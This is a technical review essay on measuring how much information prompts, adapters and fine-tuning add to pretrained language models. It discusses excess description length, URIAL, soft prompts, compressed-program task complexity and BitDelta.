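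In the experiments, small adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning when the excess description length exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable number in elicitation, and about 1 bit in teaching. The teaching figure is of the same order as the 2 to 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues' adapters could hold, so the adapters in the teaching experiments may have run out of capacity. The elicitation figure is far too low for that explanation. More likely, a very small adapter can't change the model in the directions that matter, however few bits the change requires. Donoway and colleagues regard both thresholds as observations that still need a theory.

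An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), counted parameters instead of bits. It describes training a few randomly chosen parameters of a language model and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. This fits the idea that the models already had most of what the tasks required.

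### Dependence on the training procedure

The prequential codelength depends on both the labels and the training procedure. Suppose ten training examples all call for the same one of eight familiar styles. If the model learns the style from the first example, encoding the ten labels takes 3 bits in total. If the learning rate is so low that the first pass hardly changes the model, each label takes about 3 bits and the total is about 30. Further passes can then bring both models to the same perfect score. The excess description length is 3 bits for the first model and about 30 for the second, although their data and final behavior are identical.

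A learning rate that is too high can also lengthen the code, because the model overshoots and predicts the next labels badly. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects these predictions and therefore the code's length. Bornschein and colleagues achieved much shorter codes than earlier results for several standard image datasets, using techniques such as replaying old examples between new ones and correcting the model's confidence during training.

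Donoway and colleagues call this dependence a feature, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. That is sensible, although a fixed procedure may suit one behavior better than another. To estimate how much information a behavior requires, it makes more sense to try several procedures and keep the shortest code, because each codelength is an upper bound on that information.

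The excess description length does not have this property. Poor training in the first pass makes it too high, but poor training overall can make it too low by raising the final loss that the formula subtracts. A model that learns nothing has an excess of zero, however much the data could have taught it. A low excess is therefore evidence of low conditional complexity only if the final model also reaches the performance threshold.

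The codelength also depends on the order of the examples, although it would not for an ideal learner. If the four-rule model gets the list 3, 9, 4, 7 first, the answer 9 takes 2 bits, and the answer 8 for the list 8, 3, 5 then takes none. In the opposite order, the 8 takes about 0.4 bits, because three of the four rules give it, and the 9 then takes about 1.6. The total is 2 bits either way. Training by gradient steps does not update a model this precisely, so the total can change when the examples are shuffled. If the examples are independent draws, the expected codelength is the same for every order, and the random variation in the excess per example shrinks as the dataset grows. Averaging over several shuffles reduces this variation further.

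The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. In reinforcement learning, Alice would have no labels to send. Bob could generate the same sampled answers himself with the same model and random seed, so Alice would need to send only the rewards. Morris and colleagues limit the information in the rewards to 1 bit per sampled answer, but Donoway and colleagues leave open how to define the excess in this case.

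## The shortest prompt that elicits a behavior

A developer can sometimes get a new behavior from a pretrained model without training, by placing a prompt in front of every input. The weights stay the same, so whatever the behavior requires beyond the prompt must already be in the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call this the inference-control view of adaptation. It implies that a behavior is simple for a model if a short prompt elicits it. The prompt must be short because a long one can contain a dictionary or a hundred worked examples, and a model that needs those is learning from the prompt much as it would from training data.

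### Counting a prompt in bits

A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens has 2¹⁷ entries, so naming one token takes 17 bits if all are equally likely. A 20-token prompt takes 340 bits, whether it is a plain sentence or 20 random fragments of words. Arithmetic coding reduces this to 60 bits if the tokens average 3 bits each under the model's predictions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues code their prompts this way. Their program stores the compressed prompt, decodes it with the model and places it before each input.

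The prompt with the fewest tokens may not have the fewest bits. Suppose an automated search finds ten unrelated tokens that work as well as the 20-token sentence. The model can't predict them, so encoding them takes about 170 bits, nearly three times as many as the sentence.

### From the prompt's probability to the behavior's

The cost in bits also says something about how likely the behavior is under the model's own predictions. Let the model write 20 tokens freely and then respond to an input. Call p the probability that those 20 tokens are exactly the prompt, and q the probability that the model shows the behavior after the prompt. The probability that both happen is p × q. Other 20-token texts may lead to the behavior too, and they can only raise its total probability P. So P ≥ p × q, and taking logarithms gives

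−log₂ P ≤ −log₂ p − log₂ q

The left side is the behavior's surprisal. If a 60-bit prompt elicits the behavior half the time, the surprisal is at most 60 + 1 = 61 bits.

The term for q grows when the behavior has to hold over many inputs. A model that replies in French 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 100 independent replies right, which adds 1.4 bits. At 90% per reply, the chance is about 1 in 38,000, which adds 15 bits.

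A behavior can be much more probable than its best prompt alone would make it. If 1,024 wordings are equally probable and work equally well, the total probability is 1,024 times that of one wording, and the bound drops by 10 bits, from 61 to 51. A shortest-prompt measure leaves out the other wordings, so it can give the same figure to a behavior that any polite request brings out and to one that depends on a single exact phrase.

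### URIAL

The best-known fixed prompt of this kind is URIAL, which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues designed to make a pretrained model act as a chat assistant (*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, 2023). Without such a prompt, a base model may repeat the user's question, invent further questions or add background instead of answering.

They first compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, token by token. Llama-2-7b's chat version wrote a response, and they checked how highly the base model ranked each token at its position. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to warnings and refusals. The two models disagreed less as the response went on.

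This suggested that a prompt might only have to supply the style. URIAL consists of a general description of a helpful, honest assistant, followed by three sample questions with answers. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, list numbered points and end with a short summary. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and is the same for every user. Encoding it would take about 17,000 bits at 17 bits per token, or about 3,000 at 3 bits per token. The LIMA training set, which served the same purpose, has about 750,000 tokens.

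GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages over six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

| Base model | Question in a plain template | URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A version of the prompt with one example and 543 tokens scored 4.62 on Llama-2-70b, so the full prompt is longer than necessary for that model. Mistral-7B's score was almost unchanged, at 4.64, when three different examples were used.

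The ratings may overstate what the prompt achieved. On Llama-2-7b, ordinary examples in a plain style averaged only 3.18. URIAL raised even the score for factual accuracy, from 3.56 to 4.16, although its examples contain no facts relevant to most questions. Either the style draws better content out of the model or it impresses the judge. Human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring, but style can sway people too. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a similar judge preferred the better-presented answers of a model that solved far fewer problems.

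Open models using URIAL remained weak at coding and mathematics compared with OpenAI's models, and Lin and colleagues say these tasks may still need fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise found that prompts brought only modest gains, though these came at the shortest program lengths they measured.

### Soft prompts

A model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, before processing it. In 2021, Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant introduced prompt tuning, which directly trains a few vectors at the front of the input to reduce the error on a task, while the model's weights stay frozen. These trained vectors, called a soft prompt, usually match no word. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists the difficulty of interpreting them as an open problem, along with unstable training and weaker results on small models.

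*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), by Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang, describes a stronger variant that also supplies trained vectors to the model's inner layers. Performance dropped sharply when Li and Liang trained only the input vectors. They ranked the methods from least to most expressive as text prompts, trained input vectors and full prefixes. Longer prefixes improved performance up to about 200 positions for summarizing articles but only up to 10 for turning tables into text.

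Length in positions is a misleading measure of a soft prompt. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits per number, take 655,360 bits, while ten tokens of text take at most 170. The soft prompt can hold nearly 4,000 times as much information as a text prompt of the same length.

A model can't use all of that capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use by training a single vector to make a frozen model reproduce a given text. They counted a text length as successful if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from books and 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

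Books do better than random words because the model can predict much of a book by itself. To measure what the vector adds, Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the text's codelength with the vector from its codelength without it. The vector saved about 4,900 bits on books, 4,800 on fan fiction published after the model's release and 4,500 on random words. Its capacity is therefore nearly the same whatever the text, but it does depend on the model. With Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the vector saved only about 400 bits on books.

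For Llama-3.1-8B, 4,900 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits needed to store the vector, or 1.2 bits per number. Tan and colleagues' adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per number, so trained inputs seem to store information somewhat less efficiently than trained weights. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, which was fewer than proportional growth would give. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the new information a transformer can take in by prompt tuning has an upper limit, however long the prompt, so some shortfall is eventually inevitable.

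A single trained vector can thus hold more information than the entire URIAL prompt, if URIAL is encoded at 3 bits per token. A one-vector soft prompt that elicits a behavior is good evidence that the behavior adds at most several thousand bits to the model, but no evidence that it adds only a few dozen. To support a smaller figure, a researcher would have to store the vector with fewer bits per number and check that it still elicits the behavior.

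### What prompts can reach in principle

Several theorems show that prompts can produce almost any behavior in a suitable model. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt is a list of simple instructions, such as "move left on tape A" or "write 1". The transformer carries them out one at a time and writes down each step, so it can work out the current state of the tapes from its own output.

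Qiu and colleagues set their transformer's weights by hand, and the weights contain only an interpreter. The shortest prompt that elicits a behavior from this transformer is essentially a program written from scratch, so its length is close to the behavior's absolute complexity. Prompt length measures conditional complexity only when the model has knowledge that the prompt can use.

Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if it has a suitable soft prompt. The prompt holds all the information about the function, with each vector storing one input and the function's value there. Given a new input, the model uses attention to compare it with the stored inputs and returns an average of their values, giving nearby points the most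 weight.

Reducing the approximation error requires a longer prompt. With n vectors, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary and α, which is at most 1, measures the function's smoothness. If α = 1 and d = 1, using eight times as many vectors cuts the error to a quarter. If d = 10, the same improvement takes 4,096 times as many. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarizes an earlier result of the same type, in which trained prefixes let a transformer with a single attention head approximate any continuous function on sequences.

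These results weaken the inference-control view for soft prompts, since a soft prompt can produce a behavior that the frozen weights never contained. A sensible control is to train a soft prompt of the same size on a copy of the model with random weights. If that works equally well, the pretrained weights contributed nothing specific to the behavior.

Counting gives a firm limit on what short text prompts can elicit. There are about 2³⁴⁰ prompts of up to 20 tokens and 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not. So for any model, nearly all 100-token answers have no prompt of up to 20 tokens that elicits them this reliably. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit for "hard" prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens, in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. An ordinary helpful answer is one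 of the few that a short prompt can elicit, because the limit is severe only for content that the model can't predict. For example, to make a model recite 200 random digits, which contain about 664 bits, a prompt needs about 39 tokens for almost every choice of digits.

Yu and colleagues also study how a fixed model behaves as lengths grow. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token, so a short prompt barely helps a model that predicts a long answer badly. If the prompt is much longer than the query and answer, the model gives nearly the same response to all queries that share a length and a last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some models.

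The proofs hold beyond some length that depends on the model, and they don't establish that length for any real model. URIAL's 1,011-token prompt is several times longer than the answers it elicits, which average under 200 words, and the model still attends to the question. The fading influence of a short prompt may also matter less than it seems, because the prompt may only need to get the first sentence right. Lin and colleagues found that base and fine-tuned models agree more as a response continues, presumably because the response so far has already set the style.

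### Tasks that pretraining covered

Theorems about specially built or random networks reveal little about a model trained on real data. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from the pretraining data, which it treats as coming from many tasks, each a way of generating sequences. A model that minimizes its loss on such data approaches an ideal Bayesian predictor, which assigns a probability to each task and updates it with every token, so a prompt works by changing those probabilities.

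An invented example shows how prompt length relates to complexity. Suppose the odds that a text belongs to a certain task are 1 to 1,024 before the model has read anything, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. Five examples bring the odds to even (4⁵ = 1,024), and ten bring them to 1,024 to 1. In bits, the task starts with a deficit of 10, and each example supplies 2. At that rate, a task that was rarer in pretraining needs a longer prompt.

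Genewein and colleagues argue that if the target is a single task that pretraining covered, some sequence of ordinary tokens will always bring an ideal predictor close to optimal performance. They tested this on small networks pretrained to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After n flips with k heads, the ideal pretrained predictor puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). A prompt of six flips gives 12.5% if none is heads and 25% if one is, so it can't give 20%. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads gives exactly 20%, and later flips barely change the estimate.

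Genewein and colleagues tried every sequence of six coin flips as a prompt, and none was optimal. A soft prompt of six vectors was optimal, and it kept working for 200 flips although they had trained it on sequences of 50. It put the network into an internal state that no sequence of six flips could produce.

No prompt produced optimal predictions for a slightly different target, in which the coin landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances, and the network had to infer which coin it was seeing. The pretrained network starts with a uniform distribution over all coins, and any sequence of flips concentrates that distribution around one value, so it can't form two separate peaks. Soft prompts improved the predictions but fell short of the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the transformer both reached it.

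The two-coin task can be described in one sentence, and a small adapter is enough to teach it. None of the prompts Genewein and colleagues tried, at any length, elicited it, so adapter size and prompt length give opposite results for its complexity. The networks had only one main layer and were trained only on coin flips, whereas a large language model could read the one-sentence description. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are new to a model trained on much of the internet. They expect the same limit to apply to tasks that differ substantially from everything in pretraining, and they cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which prompts and prefixes elicited existing skills but could not teach new ones.

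Even an ideal predictor that considers every computable pattern may need a very long prompt. Some prompt is guaranteed to bring it as close as desired to any computable target, but whether a short one would be enough is an open problem.

### When the search for a prompt fails

Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and many useful prompts are easy to find. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), the prompts people find give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

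The best prompt can be hard to find even for a small model. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied predictors of binary sequences, for which they could try every prompt up to some length, but they still could not always identify the best one reliably. The best prompts often looked strange, although they made more sense in light of the pretraining data, and demonstrations of the target task could be far from optimal. An example-based prompt like URIAL may therefore be much longer than necessary.

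The length of the shortest prompt can also depend on the text around it. *GenCtrl* (2026) uses two terms from control theory to describe this kind of dependence. An output is reachable from a starting text if some further input leads the model to it. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting text. In tests, current language and image models were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. A shortest prompt length measured from one starting text may therefore be too low for another, and from some starting texts no prompt may work.

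## The length of the whole adaptation program

A 20-token prompt, an adapter of 13 numbers and a set of 1,000 examples are measured in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them by turning each into a complete computer program and measuring its length in bits. The program has to contain everything the adapted system needs beyond the pretrained model.

### Task complexity

A task T, in their definition, has four parts: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S that rates an output for a given input. For GSM8K, the inputs are school mathematics problems, and S gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. The score of a program P is its expected rating on inputs drawn from p, which researchers estimate by averaging over a test set:

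score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at performance threshold δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ:

C(T_δ) = min {len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) has the same formula, except that the program can also read the model's weights θ. The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

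A program that scores 90% also scores at least 80%, so complexity never falls as the required score δ rises. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case where the task has no input and only one acceptable output.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose thresholds for "high" and "low", so they plot the best score they could reach at each program length.

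### Three kinds of program

A prompt program is a compressed prompt with a short Python script to run it. Some prompts contained only solved examples, and others added an explanation of the task, in the style of URIAL.

A data program stores compressed training examples, repeats the fine-tuning on them batch by batch, as Bob did with Alice's labels, and then answers the test questions. Bob already had the training questions, but a program has to be self-contained, so it stores them too. One program stored the full dataset, and the others stored subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples.

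An adapter program contains the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits each. Some programs used a variant in which training determines the adapter's size. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2024), each direction of an adapter has a gate that training can close. The first gate always stays open, and each later gate can be open only if the one before it is, so the number of open gates is the rank r. Training also determines the number of bits per value, q. The adapter for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs then takes q × r × (d_in + d_out) bits.

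For prompts and data, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the model's loss on the text as its compressed length, without writing out the compressed files. They counted only the finished program, so the length of an adapter program excludes the examples that trained the adapter and the search over learning rates. This is legitimate for an upper bound, because the program runs without them.

The program length excludes Python libraries, such as gptzip, which performs arithmetic coding with a language model. The scripts do count, and they range from 2,080 to 8,376 bits. The paper lists six script lengths for seven methods, so it is unclear which length goes with which method, but the two prompt methods appear to share a script of 3,704 bits.

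### What the programs achieved

The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion. They started from the last checkpoint (saved copy) of the first stage of each model's training. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. Translation is scored in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. IFEval checks whether responses obey rules that software can verify, such as using only lowercase letters.

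| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |

Before adaptation, Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU in translation, and the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, therefore raised Olmo3-32B's GSM8K accuracy by more than 40 points.

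Much of that program is the script. If the two shortest programs in the table are prompt programs, as seems likely at these lengths, the compressed prompts take only 654 bits for mathematics and 288 bits for translation. A 654-bit prompt can hardly teach arithmetic, but it can get the model to work through a problem and show it how to write the answer, guidance that a base model with a minimal template may lack. Among the earlier findings, this is closest to Wang and colleagues' result that formatting accounted for much of the improvement.

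Raising Olmo3-32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and much longer programs did not improve on that substantially. Small differences along the curve mean little, because the GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, which gives a score near 72% a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Prompts scored best at the shortest program lengths, data programs at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. This order partly depends on the kinds of adapter tested. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size to Olmo3-7B, has 2.6 million numbers and would take 42 million bits at 16 bits each, so adapters of this kind can't compete at 4,000 bits. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take 208 bits, so a program that used them would consist almost entirely of its script, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test TinyLoRA.

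Counting 16 bits per number also overstates the program's length. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters hold at most about 3.4 bits per number, and a behavior may need less than an adapter can hold. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters, compressed each one to a range of sizes without retraining, and loaded the compressed files back into the frozen model. They looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the adapter's reduction in loss on held-out examples. For mathematics, that file used 1.03 bits per number with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.41 with Qwen2.5-7B, which are 16 and 39 times less than the standard 16 bits.

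A rank-1 adapter at 1 bit per number would take about 2.6 million bits instead of 42 million, which would put it in the same length range as the data programs. The saving may be smaller, because the compressed adapters had rank 16 and so probably had more redundancy, and because keeping 90% of a gain in loss doesn't guarantee keeping 90% of a gain in accuracy. Still, the boundary between data programs and adapters on the published curves depends heavily on how compactly the experimenters store the adapter.

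### One bit per weight

Others had already tried to measure the information in fine-tuning by compressing its result. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. They kept only the sign of each entry in the difference, which takes one bit, and stored one number per matrix for the typical size of a change. They then adjusted those numbers slightly to match the compressed model's outputs to the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text.

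On GSM8K, the chat version of Llama-2-7b scored 22.7%, the compressed version 20.2% and the pretrained model 13.6%, so compression kept about 73% of the gain from fine-tuning. Losses were small on most other tests and on most of the 17 fine-tuned models in the study. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the change fine-tuning makes to the weights is redundant.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that one bit per weight is still a lot. Changing each of SmolLM3's 3 billion weights by one bit takes 3 billion bits, while the compressed GSM8K training data, the largest dataset in their experiments, takes about 30 million. A program that stores the data and repeats the fine-tuning is therefore only about a hundredth as long. Fine-tuning computes the new weights from the pretrained weights, the data, the script and the random seed, so the new weights can't add more information than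 the data, script and seed contain.

The reply is sound, but its wording is confusing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that the one-bit results "understate" the information fine-tuning adds, whereas their comparison shows that one bit per weight overstates it.

The comparison can reverse when there is a lot of training data. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion distinct tokens to turn it into an assistant. At Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb of 1 bit per token, that is more than ten times the 3 billion bits a one-bit change to each weight would take. If BitDelta worked as well on SmolLM3 as on the models in the study, storing the signs of the weight changes would be a shorter description of that fine-tuning than the training data.

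Program length also ignores running time. A data program has to retrain the model before it can answer questions, so it is no use to a company that wants to switch quickly between many fine-tuned models. BitDelta was designed for such fast switching, and one bit per weight is a good compression rate for that purpose.

David and colleagues tested a method that chose which parts of an adapter to store so as to reproduce its numbers as closely as possible. At about 1 bit per number, it had a smaller error than simple rounding (0.54 against 0.56), but it kept only 3% of the gain from fine-tuning, while rounding kept 86%. It had dropped parts of the adapter that were small but important to the behavior. Measuring a behavior's complexity therefore requires running the compressed model and scoring it, as measuring program length does.

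### Training only the output layer

Another approach is to identify which part of the network has to change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how it relates the tokens in a text to one another. To isolate it, they trained only the last layer of a base model to imitate the fine-tuned version's predictions. That layer turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token.

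Giving LLaMA-2 a new output layer was enough to remove toxic and unsafe responses completely on two tests, but it helped less with mathematics. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-weight base model scored 3.7%, the version with a new output layer 14.0%, and the chat version 23.0%. For the 13-billion-weight model, the scores were 6.6%, 22.6% and 32.4%. In one example, the adapted model set out a calculation as neatly as the chat version, but added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is not entirely superficial, because reasoning needs changes deeper in the network.

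Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B and found that the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their others. The programs are long because the output layer, which connects internal states of 4,096 numbers to a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, has about 537 million weights. At 16 bits each, these take 8.6 billion bits. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a linear layer can read it out.

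This shows that training the output layer is a poor way to find short programs, so its failure on GSM8K is weak evidence about how many bits the task needs. But Chen and colleagues asked where in the network the change happens, which program length doesn't measure. A prompt of a few hundred bits affects the computation in every layer, so by their definition the resulting behavior could be deep even though it is simple given the model.

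The effect of fine-tuning on a model's knowledge may depend on where in the model the change occurs. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models' internal representations at different stages of training and reports that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for a model's representation of a text but not for the model as a whole. In some models, including Gemma 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, less information was available after post-training at the position where the model gives its answer. A short program might recover that information, and task complexity would then barely reflect the loss.

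### Before and after post-training

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements on three versions each of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B: one with random weights, one from the end of the first stage of pretraining, and the final post-trained model.

Pretraining made high scores reachable. The best program found for the random version of Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval, while the best found for the pretrained version scored 67.6% and 68.5%. The random version presumably reached 26.6% by luck, since a jumble of characters can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas".

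The pretrained version needed long programs to reach its best scores, and at 100,000 bits it still performed far below its maximum. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little on either task, and SmolLM3's best scores rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

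Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing out what the model learned in pretraining. The measurement alone cannot establish that interpretation, because conditional complexity falls whenever information moves from the program into the model, whatever its source. If a developer fine-tuned a model to recite 200 random digits, the shortest program for reciting them would shrink from several hundred bits to a brief request, even though the model learned nothing about them in pretraining.

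Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the fall in complexity. To separate the effects, they also measured complexity on translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the scores and program lengths they discuss in the text all come from GSM8K and IFEval.

The two checkpoints are also separated by mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on selected data. Mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, about 85 times as many as its post-training data, and 150 billion for Olmo3-7B, more than three times as many as Olmo 3's post-training data.

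According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, the mid-training data included instructions, worked mathematics and long reasoning examples. In trials on earlier versions of the model, a mix without mathematics, code or reasoning examples averaged 27.5 on the developers' mathematics tests, while the final mix averaged 57.3. The developers removed passages that matched their benchmarks, including GSM8K, so the gain probably did not come from memorized test questions. Some of the apparent effect of post-training on Olmo3-7B must therefore have happened before that stage began.

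The pretrained checkpoint alone provides better evidence that the abilities were already there. A program of 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-7B's GSM8K score from under 30% to 67.6%, whereas its developers used about 180 gigabytes of post-training data. The program's small size suggests that the model needed little new information to reach this score. This result is not evidence about the higher scores that only the post-trained models reached.

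The claim that adapting a pretrained model sometimes takes a program of gigabytes is weaker than it looks. Fifty billion bits is the size of all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program presumably stores the whole fine-tuned model. The reply to BitDelta also applies here. A program that stored the 30 million bits of compressed training data and repeated the fine-tuning exactly would produce the same weights and the same score, and be less than a thousandth as long.

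The data programs did not achieve this, possibly because of their learning rates. They used 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, while the runs that stored the full model used 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Changing a learning rate takes only a few characters of code.

The curve also understates what long programs can achieve. A program of 50 billion bits could contain SmolLM3's post-trained weights, and the definition allows this. With a short prompt added, it would score close to 82.8% on GSM8K, while the curve for the pretrained checkpoint shows 58.4% at that length. The curve flattens at the best result of three strategies trained on one dataset, so the flat end doesn't show that the pretrained model can't do better.

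### Why the reduction is an inference

Every measured length is an upper bound on the minimum, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower theirs. They fine-tuned on a small set of examples, recorded how each batch changed the weights, and then trained a few extra numbers that scaled each change in each layer. The program stored the examples and the extra numbers. In extensive experiments, they found that these programs did no better than the existing ones, and they say it is unclear whether their curves are close to the true minimum or this particular idea failed.

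Their hypothesis also requires that the tasks be complex without a model, but they did not measure C(T_δ). They say only that a program for solving mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. The experiment with random weights offers some support, since the same methods and training data produced no progress on GSM8K with the random Olmo3-7B. But these searches covered only programs that adapt a large network.

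The post-trained SmolLM3 scores about 82% on GSM8K, so the absolute complexity C(T_δ) at that score is at most about 50 billion bits, the size of a program that contains the model's weights and a short prompt. Since C(T_δ | θ) can't be negative, I(T_δ; θ), the information a pretrained model holds about GSM8K at that threshold, is also at most about 50 billion bits for any model. Showing that a model holds a large amount would require a lower bound on C(T_δ), and nobody has one for a practical task like this. The reduction from billions of bits to a few thousand is therefore very plausible but unproven.

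The missing lower bound also affects Vergara-Browne and colleagues' suggestion that their measure could help judge whether releasing a model's weights is safe. They reason that if I(T_δ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, the release makes the task no easier. Evaluators can't compute that quantity without C(T_δ). They can search for a short program that makes the model perform the dangerous task, and finding one proves that anyone with the weights needs to add very little. If they find only long programs, someone else may still find a shorter one after the release.

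## How far the numbers depend on the way they are measured

The measured complexity of a behavior also depends on the pretrained model and the researcher's procedure. To find the smallest adapter for a task, a researcher has to choose a threshold, the weights to change, a learning rate, a stopping point, a number format and a kind of training signal. If changing only one of these choices shifts the result, the measurement depends partly on the procedure. The shifts can be large enough to reverse the order of two tasks ranked by measured complexity.

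### Two projections that rank tasks differently

Aghajanyan and colleagues used two versions of random projection. The direct intrinsic dimension (DID) applies one projection to the whole network:

weights = θ + Pz

The structure-aware intrinsic dimension (SAID) also trains a scale λᵢ for each of the network's m layers:

weights of layer i = θᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

The m scales count toward the total d, which leaves d − m numbers for z. Training can set λᵢ near zero to keep a layer close to its pretrained weights, or raise it to change that layer more. Under DID, a change in z that helps in one layer also changes the weights of all the others.

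| Pretrained model | MRPC, SAID | QQP, SAID | MRPC, DID | QQP, DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 322 | 774 |

For BERT-Large, MRPC is simpler than QQP under SAID but more complex under DID. On MRPC, BERT-Large has a lower intrinsic dimension than BERT-Base under SAID but a higher one under DID.

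For BERT-Large, the SAID gap between MRPC and QQP is only 16%, or about two steps between the values of d that the researchers tried, which were about 7% apart. Under DID, QQP needs little more than half as many numbers as MRPC, a gap less likely to be noise. Large gaps persist when the projection changes. For BERT-Base, QQP needs five times as many numbers as MRPC under both versions.

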